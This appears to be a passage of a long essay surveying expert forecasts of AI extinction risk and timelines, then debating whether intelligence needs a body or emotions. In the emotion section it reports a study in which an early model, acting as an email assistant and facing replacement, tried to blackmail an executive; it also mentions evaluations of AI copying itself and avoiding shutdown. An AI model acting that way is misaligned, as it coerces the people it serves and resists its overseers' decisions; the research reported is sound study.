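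About 68% of these researchers thought that superhuman AI was more likely to turn out well than badly. But 48% of those optimists, about a third of the whole sample, also gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome. More than half of respondents thought that false information, authoritarian control and worsening inequality each deserved substantial or extreme concern. Respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, but broadly agreed that research on reducing the risks should have a higher priority.

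AI Impacts published the 2024 round of its survey only in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, reports that over half of respondents put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10% or more, and that 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority. He argues that the survey counts against the theory that AI companies invented the danger to promote themselves, because most respondents were academics.

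The typical estimate may not have doubled in a year, although it appears to have. In 2023 AI Impacts asked the extinction question in three versions, and the one about humans being unable to control advanced AI already had a median of 10%. The phrase that Alexander quotes appears in all three, so the apparent doubling could reflect a change of mind or a different version of the question. He expects that a survey today would produce higher numbers, which is plausible given how much AI has improved since 2024.

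### 2047 or 2116?

Grace and her colleagues asked about human-level AI in two ways. "High-level machine intelligence" arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labour" arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. In both cases, they asked respondents to consider only what would be feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it.

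| Milestone | Respondents | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% date in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 1,714 | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Every occupation | 774 | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

This is very odd. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job, and the date for all jobs should not be much later than the date for all tasks. Yet the gap was more than sixty years in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Different people answered the two questions, so the gap does not mean that any one person gave inconsistent answers.

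Grace and colleagues do not know the cause but suggest several possibilities. Only in the task question were people told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupation question came last, after respondents had been asked about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then asked to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such a job may well have led them to give a later date. Respondents may also have thought of "occupations" as including more physical work, or may have answered about adoption despite the instruction.

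The dates also depend on how respondents are asked to give their forecasts. Half of them gave the year by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being reached. The other half gave the chance that it would be reached within periods such as 10, 20 or 50 years. For high-level machine intelligence, the 50% point was 17 years away with the first method and 34 years away with the second.

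To get a single date, Grace and her colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves and found the year at which the average crossed 50%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement, and reanalyses the data with the task and occupation questions combined. In the combined data, the middle half of individual respondents' 50% dates runs from around 2045 to some time after 2120. The date in a headline such as "experts expect human-level AI in 2047" therefore comes from averaging widely differing answers to one wording of the question.

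The direction of change is more reliable than any of the dates, because AI Impacts asked almost identical questions in each survey. The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then thirteen years earlier between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT came out. Even some of the revised forecasts have already proved much too slow, such as 22 years for AI to prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals and 27 years to solve a famous open problem.

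### Does the field expect today's methods to get there?

In 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, mostly academics. 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Sceptics often cite this figure, but it doesn't show whether respondents expect other approaches to succeed. LeCun, for example, could agree with the 76% and still expect machines to surpass us. About 70% of respondents opposed a halt to AGI research that would last until there was a way to fully control the results.

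The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) found a similar division when it surveyed 350 experts about 2035. About 46% expected only a few actors to be able to develop frontier AI, 54% expected dozens of states and other groups to be able to, and hardly anyone expected something in between. CFR suspects that the first group expects progress to come from scaling, which would keep frontier AI expensive to develop, while the second expects breakthroughs to make it cheap.

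For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, a standard part of the doomers' case. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas.

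Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) concludes that most researchers are unworried because they have not studied the question. This is one possible explanation for Field's correlation, and it fits the Harvard study, in which people new to the argument changed their views most. But the correlation could also arise because people who find the danger implausible have little reason to learn its vocabulary. A survey taken at one moment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

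### What worries researchers most

O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London (UCL) ran a still larger survey in the summer of 2024 and drew a much less alarming conclusion. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, they asked whether the "few powerful voices" in the public debate represented the field. According to Tech Brew (2025), 54% of the 4,260 researchers thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were about equal and 9% thought the risks were greater.

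The UCL team also asked an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and sorted thousands of written answers by hand. They summarise the result in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, subtitled "Our survey suggests not". The 3% in Intelligibberish's headline appears to be the share who named existential risk.

The UCL result is consistent with AI Impacts' findings. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may still worry most about disinformation, which is already here, just as the voters who feared extinction ranked other issues higher. The result is good evidence that few researchers are preoccupied with extinction, but nobody asked them how likely it was, so it is poor evidence that they rule it out.

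Even specialists in AI risk differ widely over which risks concern them most. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts answer, see how the group answered and then reconsider. Each of its 272 experts picked the three risks, out of 24, that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. If they had picked at random, about 12.5% would have chosen each risk. Only 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most popular answer, followed by concentration of power at 23.5% and disinformation at 22.1%. "Dangerous capabilities", which is closer to what doomers fear, was chosen by 21.6%. MIT Sloan, where part of the team works, reports that the experts still judged the catastrophic risks to be far above the usual thresholds for what society tolerates.

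More recent evidence suggests growing unease. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In September 2026, CBS News found similar support among the American public, at 55%. The 2025 AAAI result does not necessarily conflict with these findings, because someone can oppose a halt and still favour a slowdown.

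### Are experts calmer than the public?

Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 AI experts living in the United States and 5,410 ordinary American adults in 2024. The two surveys, published in April 2025, shared many of the same questions.

| Answer | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the country over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
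| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| AI will benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| Government will not go far enough in regulating AI | 56% | 58% |

The last row shows, surprisingly, that experts who expect to benefit from AI are no more confident than anyone else that governments will control it. Among experts, men were far more likely than women to expect AI to have a positive effect on the country.

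Experts and the public probably differ much less over extinction than over jobs. Pew did not ask either group for a probability of extinction, and pollsters rarely put AI Impacts' question to the public. But a researcher who answers 5% could easily share the concern about human survival that 73% of Americans reported to Quinnipiac. Experts and the public disagree mainly about whether the likely future, in which humans survive, will be pleasant.

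### When forecasters tried to persuade each other

Surveys collect opinions without challenging them, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies predictions about rare and distant events, wanted to see how debate would affect those opinions. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and included 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events. Participants made forecasts alone, then debated them within teams and then across teams, with prizes for persuasive reasoning.

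By the end, the AI experts' median chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. For a lesser catastrophe, in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 12% and about 2%. Months of argument had hardly narrowed the gap between the groups. Individual answers also varied enormously. Even without the seven people who answered exactly zero, the 5th percentile for extinction was about one in a million and the 95th was 37%.

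One explanation is that the participants had not engaged deeply enough. The institute tested this in 2023 with an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find the source of their disagreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), by Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues, describes the project. It brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical, mostly superforecasters, to read, debate and question outside experts for eight weeks. Neither group changed its forecasts much. The worried group finished with a median of 20% for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, defined as extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, and the sceptics finished with a median of 0.12%.

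So neither ignorance of the other side's case nor different expectations about the next few years explains the gap. The two groups looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The researchers estimated that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap.

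The deeper disagreements were about the longer term and how to reason. Sceptics started from the slow pace of past change and the difficulty of killing everyone, and wanted strong evidence before moving from that position. The worried group thought that building something more capable than ourselves was dangerous by default, so the burden of proof lay with those who expected safety.

When the question covered the next thousand years and included severe harm short of extinction, the worried group gave a 40% probability and the sceptics 30%. The sceptics doubt that the danger is close more than they doubt that it exists, and their 0.12% estimate depends heavily on slow AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that superforecasters underestimated the last 18 months of progress by more than AI experts did. Underestimating AI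 progress doesn't refute the sceptics' view that humanity is hard to kill, but it weakens the part of their case that relies on having plenty of time.

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and successful forecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a round from April and May 2026 that asked about a "rapid" scenario for AI progress, among other things. An earlier result from the panel shows how easily such numbers can be misread. Each expert had predicted what share of the panel would, in 2030, pick the rapid scenario as the closest match to reality. The institute reported the result as experts giving the scenario a 23% chance by 2030, but a person could expect 23% of colleagues to pick it while thinking it almost certain not to happen. The institute corrected its wording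 after a critic pointed this out.

### Who answers, and what they answer

In 2023, 85% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted did not take part. If all of them would have given less than 5%, the share of the field giving 5% or more would be about 8% rather than half. Bias that extreme is unlikely, but the calculation shows how much the result depends on who replied.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* makes a good case that the bias is small. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", respondents were paid, and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit over the mention of extinction. In the journal version of the 2023 paper, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report that most demographic groups responded at similar rates. Women, however, responded at about two-thirds of the overall rate and expected less extreme outcomes, but they made up only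 about a tenth of the people contacted.

The strongest evidence that committed doomers could not have produced the headline figure comes from respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate for the risk of extinction or disempowerment was also 5%. But if people who have barely considered the subject give the same answer as everyone else, the 5% may reflect little expertise.

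AI Impacts also compares its survey with UCL's, which had a response rate of 4% and apparently excluded a fifth of completed questionnaires. AI Impacts is not a neutral judge of a rival survey, but the comparison is fair, and the UCL figures on benefits and risks deserve at least as much caution as those from AI Impacts.

Self-selection matters far more in smaller groups. The audience for Nate Soares's talk at Harvard gave an average estimate of about 50% beforehand, compared with the researchers' 16.2%, and Kestin and Soares attributed the difference partly to who chose to attend. A February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders has the same problem, because its data come from 59 people at a summit on existential risk who agreed to publish their answers. Their answers can show what people in AI safety believe, but their agreement is not evidence that they are right, since few people spend their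 careers on a danger they consider negligible.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, was invited to take part in the 2023 survey but refused after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complains that many of them are written from the doomers' perspective. For some, respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which not every researcher accepts, and he thinks almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming headline. O’Donovan and colleagues also argue that the survey's framing undermines its findings.

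Dietterich is right about the questions that assume superhuman machines. Because such machines may never arrive, a 5% chance of disaster if they do means an overall chance below 5%. But the three versions of the extinction question were about future AI in general, without that assumption, and their median answers were no lower. AI Impacts adds that half of the respondents considered everyday harms such as misinformation before anyone mentioned extinction to them.

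The 5% figure may also overstate what respondents believe, because someone who thinks an event very unlikely may write down a small round number even if they believe the chance is one in ten thousand. The Forecasting Research Institute has found this among members of the public. When it asked for odds instead of percentages, and gave examples of very rare events for comparison, the typical estimate of extinction from AI fell from a few per cent to less than one in a million. The effect may be smaller for AI researchers, who are more used to numbers, but this still seems a better reason to distrust the 5% than any bias in who replied.

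### Is a p(doom) a measurement?

In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) objects that no data support p(doom) figures, which look like the output of a calculation. She also objects that the figure of more than 10% given by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic lent authority to "an otherwise wild claim". Shendruk herself misstates his deadline, paraphrasing him as predicting doom by 2030 when he had written "within the next decade". Her error supports her point, since people tend to remember the number and forget its deadline.

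The published figures differ in almost everything else as well.

| Who | Estimate | Of what | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | 5% or 10% (medians) | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No date in two versions; 100 years in the third |
| Tournament's AI experts, 2022 | 3% (median) | Extinction | 2100 |
| Tournament's superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% (median) | Extinction | 2100 |
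| Worried group in the adversarial collaboration | 20% (median) | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | 2100 |
| Sceptical group in the same study | 0.12% (median) | The same | 2100 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% to 50% | AI destroying humanity | No date |
| Paul Christiano | 50% | "Doom" | Shortly after human-level AI |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI | About 80% | AI killing everyone | No date |
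| Evan Hubinger | More than 10% | Human extinction | Within ten years |

Alexander supplies the figures for Hinton, Christiano and Kokotajlo. Christiano's figure covers only the period after human-level AI exists, so comparing it with Hubinger's requires a guess about when that will be. The term "disempowerment" is even vaguer. One respondent to a survey of people in AI safety wondered how much control most of us have over our time even today.

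Better definitions would not be enough to make estimates of extinction risk from AI reliable. In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters have no past cases to count, as insurers do with fires, and no theory to calculate from, as astronomers do with asteroids. That leaves personal judgement, which they think gains no special authority from being written as a percentage.

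Forecasters normally earn trust by having their predictions scored against outcomes, but this hardly works for forecasts of human extinction. Nobody would be left to score them if humanity died out. A common method squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If humanity survives to 2100, the tournament's AI experts would have a penalty of 0.0009 for their 3% forecast, and the superforecasters about 0.00001 for their 0.38%. It would take many other forecasts to tell whether that difference reflected skill or luck.

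Avoiding catastrophe until 2100 would be only weak evidence about which forecast was right, even between the two extremes. Suppose someone in 2026 finds the worried group's 20% and the sceptics' 0.12% equally credible. The worried group's forecast implies an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe until 2100, and the sceptics' forecast implies a 99.88% chance. If the world did avoid it, she should favour the sceptics by only 56 to 44.

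Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, argues that researchers can still investigate mechanisms and test the components of a forecast, provided they define the event, state their assumptions and explain what would change their minds. He also warns against multiplying guessed probabilities when the uncertainties are linked. Carlsmith's method avoids the mathematical mistake because each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, but people may still find it hard to imagine those conditions properly.

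In her reply for AI Impacts, Grace argues that the forecasts refute the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried, and that the public would have good reason to relax if that claim were true. This is a more modest argument than critics sometimes suppose, since she does not call the forecasts reliable. The surveys support her on this point. Even if the true median is 1% instead of 5%, a large number of researchers are unwilling to call their own field safe.

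She also argues that governments cannot avoid guessing, because any decision to speed up AI or to regulate it depends on some view of the danger, even if nobody states a number. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that a government can choose policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates. That works well for cheap measures such as safety research, which a risk of either 1% or 20% would justify. It helps much less with a costly measure such as a long halt to AI development, where someone who puts the risk at 20% and someone who puts it at 0.12% will want different policies.

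## Does intelligence need a living body and emotions?

The kind of intelligence that doomers worry about mostly does not need a living body or emotions. People who disagree usually make one of four claims: that good decisions need emotion, that common sense needs a body, that only living things can care about anything, or that only living things can be conscious. These claims are easy to confuse because a language model has no body, no metabolism and no confirmed feelings. But someone can accept one and reject the rest, and their consequences are very different. If either of the first two were true in its strongest form, an AI without a body could not have helped to prove the most famous conjecture in mathematics, as one did in 2026. The claim about consciousness could be true without making any machine less capable.

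### Do good decisions need emotion?

The neurologist Antonio Damasio argued that intelligence does need a living body and emotions, based on patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain just above the eyes. These patients often did well on intelligence tests but made terrible decisions about money, work and other people. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), he describes offering one of them two dates for his next appointment. The man spent almost half an hour comparing the dates, considering his other engagements and the likely weather. When Damasio finally picked one for him, he calmly agreed.

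Damasio called his explanation the somatic marker hypothesis. When a choice turns out badly, the brain learns to connect it with an unpleasant bodily state, such as a tightening in the gut. The next time the same option comes up, that state (or the brain's imitation of it) returns as a warning before the person starts reasoning. This rules out bad options early and leaves fewer to think about. Someone without these warnings can reason well but never reach a decision, or can know which option is better and still not take it.

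Damasio, Antoine Bechara and their colleagues at the University of Iowa tested the idea with a card game, now known as the Iowa gambling task. The player starts with $2,000 of play money and draws cards from four decks. Every card pays something, but some also carry a penalty. The game stops after 100 cards, though players don't know this in advance.

| Deck | Win per card | Penalties per ten cards | Pattern of penalties | Net result per ten cards |
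|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $1,250 | Frequent and smaller | −$250 |
| B | $100 | $1,250 | Rare and large | −$250 |
| C | $50 | $250 | Frequent and smaller | +$250 |
| D | $50 | $250 | Rare and large | +$250 |

The best-known experiment with the game, *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), compared ten healthy people with six patients. Electrodes on the players' skin detected slight sweating, a sign of emotional arousal. After 20 cards, and then after every ten, the experimenters stopped the game and asked the players what they thought was going on. On average, healthy players had a hunch about the decks by around card 50 and could explain it by around card 80. Before that, they had already started to prefer the good decks and to sweat before reaching for a bad one. The patients never developed this anticipatory sweating, and some of them kept choosing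 the bad decks even after working out which ones they were.

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, doubted that the healthy players had known so little. The Iowa team had asked vague questions ("Tell me all you know about what is going on in this game"), which people often answer incompletely. Maia and McClelland put the same questions to 20 students and got similar results. They had another 20 fill in a detailed questionnaire, rating each deck and estimating what it paid and how often it lost. When first asked, after 20 cards, most of these players already knew which decks were doing best. Nearly everyone who was choosing well could give a good reason for it.

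Maia and McClelland also suggested that the patients did poorly because they had trouble unlearning a good first impression of Deck B, which pays $100 nine times in a row before its first penalty, a loss of $1,250. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah reordered the cards to remove that early advantage, patients with the same kind of brain damage did about as well as healthy people.

In *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005) replied that they had never claimed that good choices depend on ignorance. Their hypothesis is that knowledge needs an emotional signal to assist it, whether or not the person is conscious of either. The main evidence is that some patients know the right answer and still choose the wrong one. The researchers also argue that giving up a deck that used to pay well requires a "stop" signal, and that this signal is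 emotional. This is a reasonable defence, but it makes the hypothesis less of an obstacle to AI, because the more broadly we define an emotional signal, the easier it is for a machine to have one.

The sweating is also weaker evidence than it first seemed. Maia and McClelland had not measured it, so Fernie and Tunney repeated the study on 32 people with skin electrodes, in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge* (2013). After about 40 cards, most players knew enough to choose well, and before that their sweating did not differ between good and bad decks. Fernie and Tunney add that the difference in sweating in the 1997 experiment was never statistically significant.

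*Sweating the small stuff* (Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues, 2019) pooled the research on healthy players. Across 15 studies, the correlation between anticipatory sweating and success at the game was 0.22, so sweating accounts for about 5% of the variation in how well people play. Across eight studies, the difference in sweating between good and bad decks was even smaller (r = 0.10). Both figures are probably too high, because studies that found nothing are less likely to have been published.

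If the game requires bodily feelings, language models should be bad at it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, gave it to five models and 120 people, after changing the wording and payoffs so that the models couldn't rely on having read about it. All five models did significantly better than the people. Four scored close to two standard algorithms that can be written in a few lines of code. One usually takes the deck with the best average so far and occasionally tries another at random. The other gives extra credit to decks it has seldom tried, in case they are better than they look.

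But in the card game, players see the result of every choice in dollars. Damasio's patient had no such score when he compared his two dates, and no way to tell when he had thought about them enough. Any thinker needs a way to pick out the considerations that deserve attention and to know when to stop deliberating. The best reply to Damasio is that thinkers do need this, but it doesn't have to be a feeling. Many AI systems learn a value function, an estimate of how well things are likely to turn out from a given position. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used one to judge positions without playing every game to the end. In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that human emotions do the same job, and gave the example of a patient very like Damasio's.

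Language models may have absorbed something closer to emotion from human writing. In *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic researchers asked the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write stories about characters experiencing 171 different emotions, then identified the pattern of internal activity that went with each one. When a user claimed to have taken painkillers, the pattern for "afraid" grew stronger as the claimed dose became more dangerous.

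The researchers then strengthened or weakened the patterns. In one test, they had the model play an email assistant and gave it information showing that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. An early version of the model tried to blackmail him 22% of the time. Strengthening the pattern for desperation raised that rate, while strengthening the pattern for calm lowered it. Weakening the pattern for nervousness also led to more blackmail, which is roughly what Damasio would predict for someone who had lost an internal alarm. Anthropic stresses that these results don't show whether the model feels anything.

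Emotional text has less effect than these direct changes. Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, had small open models imagine a scene that would provoke an emotion such as anger, then play the Iowa game. On average the emotion made no significant difference, although in some set-ups anger made the models less sensitive to penalties. One possible reason for the weak effect is that the emotion patterns Anthropic found mostly follow the passage a model is reading or writing, and do not persist as a mood would.

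Damasio's claim can still hold if "emotion" means any internal signal that marks options as good or bad before reasoning is complete. Every competent decision-maker probably has such a signal, and engineers could build one into a machine or training could produce one. The claim that the signal must come from a feeling body looks much weaker. It explains little of how healthy people play the game Damasio's team designed, and the machines that beat them had no bodies.

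### Do common sense and meaning need a body?

The classic argument that intelligence needs a body comes from *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), by the Berkeley philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. He was criticising the AI programs of the time, which stored knowledge as explicit facts and rules. Any rule has exceptions, so the program needs a second rule about when to apply the first, a third about when to apply the second, and so on. Dreyfus thought people avoid this regress because they don't start from rules. They have bodies with needs and skills, so they see a chair as something to sit on without first working out what it is for.

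In 1960, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued that no program could reliably translate "The box was in the pen", because a translator has to know that a box is too big for a writing pen but would fit in a child's playpen. Human readers work this out without noticing. Language models can now work it out too, without any physical experience of boxes or pens.

Dreyfus's regress does not apply directly to these models, because a neural network learns from examples and nobody writes its rules. He took networks more seriously for this reason in the 1992 edition of his book, but he doubted that a network would generalise as we do unless it shared our bodies and needs. Language models seem to avoid this requirement by learning from text written by billions of people with bodies, who had already decided what was worth mentioning. In Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of the book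 *What Is Intelligence?*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google describes these models as distillations of humanity's collective intelligence.

Some evidence suggests that people can also learn this way. Judy Kim and colleagues (2021) found that adults who had been blind from birth understood colour much as sighted people do. They expected two lemons to be the same colour, but not two cars. They must have learned most of this from conversation. The finding makes it harder to argue that a person must experience something directly to reason about it, though a strict defender of Dreyfus could reply that blind people still have bodies, and that their other senses helped give the words meaning.

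Enactivists make a more radical claim than Dreyfus. In *The Embodied Mind* (1991), Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch argue that an organism thinks by acting in its surroundings rather than by processing information about a world that is already there. They cite a 1963 experiment in which Richard Held and Alan Hein raised pairs of kittens in the dark, apart from some hours each day in a kind of carousel. One kitten walked and pulled the other around in a basket, so both saw much the same things. The kitten that had walked learned to place its paws and avoid drops by sight, while the kitten in the basket did not. This is good evidence that an animal has to move in order to connect sight with movement, but it is no evidence that a mathematician has to move in order to do mathematics.

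In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec noticed that it was fairly easy to get a computer to do well at draughts or intelligence tests, but extremely hard to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This is the opposite of what people find easy and hard, and is now known as Moravec's paradox. He explained that seeing and moving had evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought had evolved for only a very short time. We find walking easy because our brains have so much machinery for it. Sceptics often cite the paradox to show how far machines have to go, but it is awkward for anyone who thinks that reasoning grows out of bodily skill, because on that view machines should have mastered bodily skills first.

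### The Riemann hypothesis as a test

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, puts a tight limit on how far the number of primes below any given number can differ from the estimate given by a known formula. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced on 20 November 2026 that he and Claude had proved it. The proof is about 17 million lines long and is written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day.

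It followed other successes. In October, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that AI had proved a weaker version of the conjecture and that human experts had since worked through the argument. Harrison Dupré (2026) notes in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that in September a model helped OpenAI solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids. These results show that abstract reasoning at the highest level does not require a body.

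The proof is weaker evidence on whether judgement needs a body and emotions, because Alpöge has both. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026), but argues that current AI could not have reached it alone. He points out that Alpöge guided the work for months, so a brilliant human supplied the instincts about where to look. That fits Alpöge's account, in which he steered the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together. But Alpöge also credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, which would be surprising if mathematical insight needed a gut feeling.

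A follower of Damasio might reply that Lean took the place of the gut feeling, because a program that checks every step gives a clear outside signal of success or failure, much as the card game does. This seems to be the best remaining defence of the first claim. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky, who finds the proof alarming, limits its lesson to tasks with a definite test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as expecting the methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Yudkowsky does not find this limit comforting, because he thinks improving AI itself is one of those tasks.

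The machines look weaker where there is no such test. The proof runs to 250,000 pages and came without a paper to explain it. Marcus calls it "hardly elegant" and says nobody has yet drawn general lessons from it about how to do mathematics. A good mathematician also has to decide which problems are worth years of work and which proof will help others understand the subject, and no program can check those decisions. Li and colleagues found a simpler version of this gap in a second gambling game, where players saw the odds before placing each bet. People bet more as the odds improved, whereas two of the models staked about 90% every time. Those two had the best scores in the study, so their rigidity helped in a game where only the total counted, but it would be risky for anyone who could go bankrupt.

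Physical skill lags much further behind. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, AI systems controlled a robot through 50 household chores in a realistic simulation. The winning entry scored 26%, including credit for partly finished chores. Robots have improved since, but no machine has done anything in housework comparable to what Claude has done in number theory. Moravec would have expected this gap. It does not support the claim that thought depends on a body, because robots have bodies and still struggle. A more likely cause is a shortage of data. People have written down an enormous amount of what they think, but hardly anyone has recorded the forces in their fingers as they fold a shirt.

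The second claim is defensible only if it is narrowed to particular skills or to where knowledge originally comes from. A machine may need practice with a body to become good at plumbing, and language models certainly get their common sense from creatures with bodies. But a machine that has already learned from the written record does not need to repeat the experiences behind it, just as a student does not need to rediscover fire.

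### Can anything matter to a machine that is not alive?

Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio moved the argument from decisions to needs in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019). Homeostasis is the process by which a living thing keeps its temperature, blood sugar and other internal conditions within survivable limits. An animal therefore has its own reason to treat some things as good and others as bad. Today's robots have no such reason, because nothing that happens to them matters to them. Man and Damasio proposed building robots from soft materials full of sensors, so that the robots could be damaged and would have to look after themselves. The two researchers argued that such a machine might develop something equivalent to feelings and might behave more intelligently as a result.

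Man, Damasio and Hartmut Neven (2022) later tried a simple version in software. They trained neural networks to recognise images of digits and clothing, but what a network recognised could change its own ability to learn, so a mistake could harm it. When the meanings of the labels kept changing, these vulnerable networks adapted better than ordinary ones, and their advantage was greatest when the changes came fastest. The experiment supports the idea that having something at stake is useful. It also suggests that life is not necessary, because it ran on an ordinary computer. Man and Damasio explain how engineers could give a machine needs, so it is hard to use their work to argue that machines can never have them.

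The biologist Johannes Jaeger and his colleagues do think there is a permanent barrier. In *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024), they argue that an algorithm can only solve a problem in a "small world", which somebody has already defined with a fixed set of symbols, permitted steps and a goal. Organisms live in a large world, where nothing is labelled and only a few of countless features matter. A bacterium can pick those out because it constantly produces and repairs itself, and whatever helps or threatens that process is relevant to it. In a biological version of Dreyfus's regress of rules, they conclude that no algorithm could fully capture this ability, because a programmer would first have to decide what was relevant.

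One reply is that machines already seem to do some of what the argument rules out. People routinely give language models vague requests, and the models usually work out which details matter. Anthropic describes an occasion when Claude, asked to work on the Riemann hypothesis, failed to prove it but came up with a new result in the same area of mathematics. Claude then offered to write the result up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it, though the original request had specified neither task.

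Jaeger could answer that Claude's sense of what deserves a paper comes from mathematicians, who are alive. That is surely right, but our own sense of relevance came from natural selection, which doesn't care about anything and still produced animals that care about food and their young. So the fact that a training process doesn't care about anything doesn't show that the networks it produces can't. Jaeger would still need to explain why selection among organisms can produce this ability but selection among networks never can.

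Agüera y Arcas rejects the boundary between life and computation, partly because of an experiment that he and his colleagues published in 2024. They filled a computer's memory with short strings of random code, then repeatedly joined two strings, ran them as a program and separated them again. Nobody had written instructions for copying, but in many runs of the experiment, programs that copied themselves appeared and took over. He sees reproduction as computation from the beginning, with DNA as the program.

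In the Antikythera chapter, he counts AI among the major transitions in evolution, such as the origin of complex cells. In each transition, smaller units combined into larger ones, became able to reproduce only together, divided the work between them and found new ways to pass on information. City dwellers already depend on machines for their survival in a similar way. He thinks people and AI are now forming another such partnership, and on this view AI is another form of life.

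The experiment weakens the idea that life must involve something no computer could contain. But it doesn't show that today's AI is alive in Jaeger's sense, because AI doesn't maintain itself the way a bacterium does when it repairs its own cell wall. People repair the data centres and pay for the electricity. Agüera y Arcas could argue that the partnership between people and AI maintains itself, but then the living thing would be the whole partnership, including people, rather than the AI alone.

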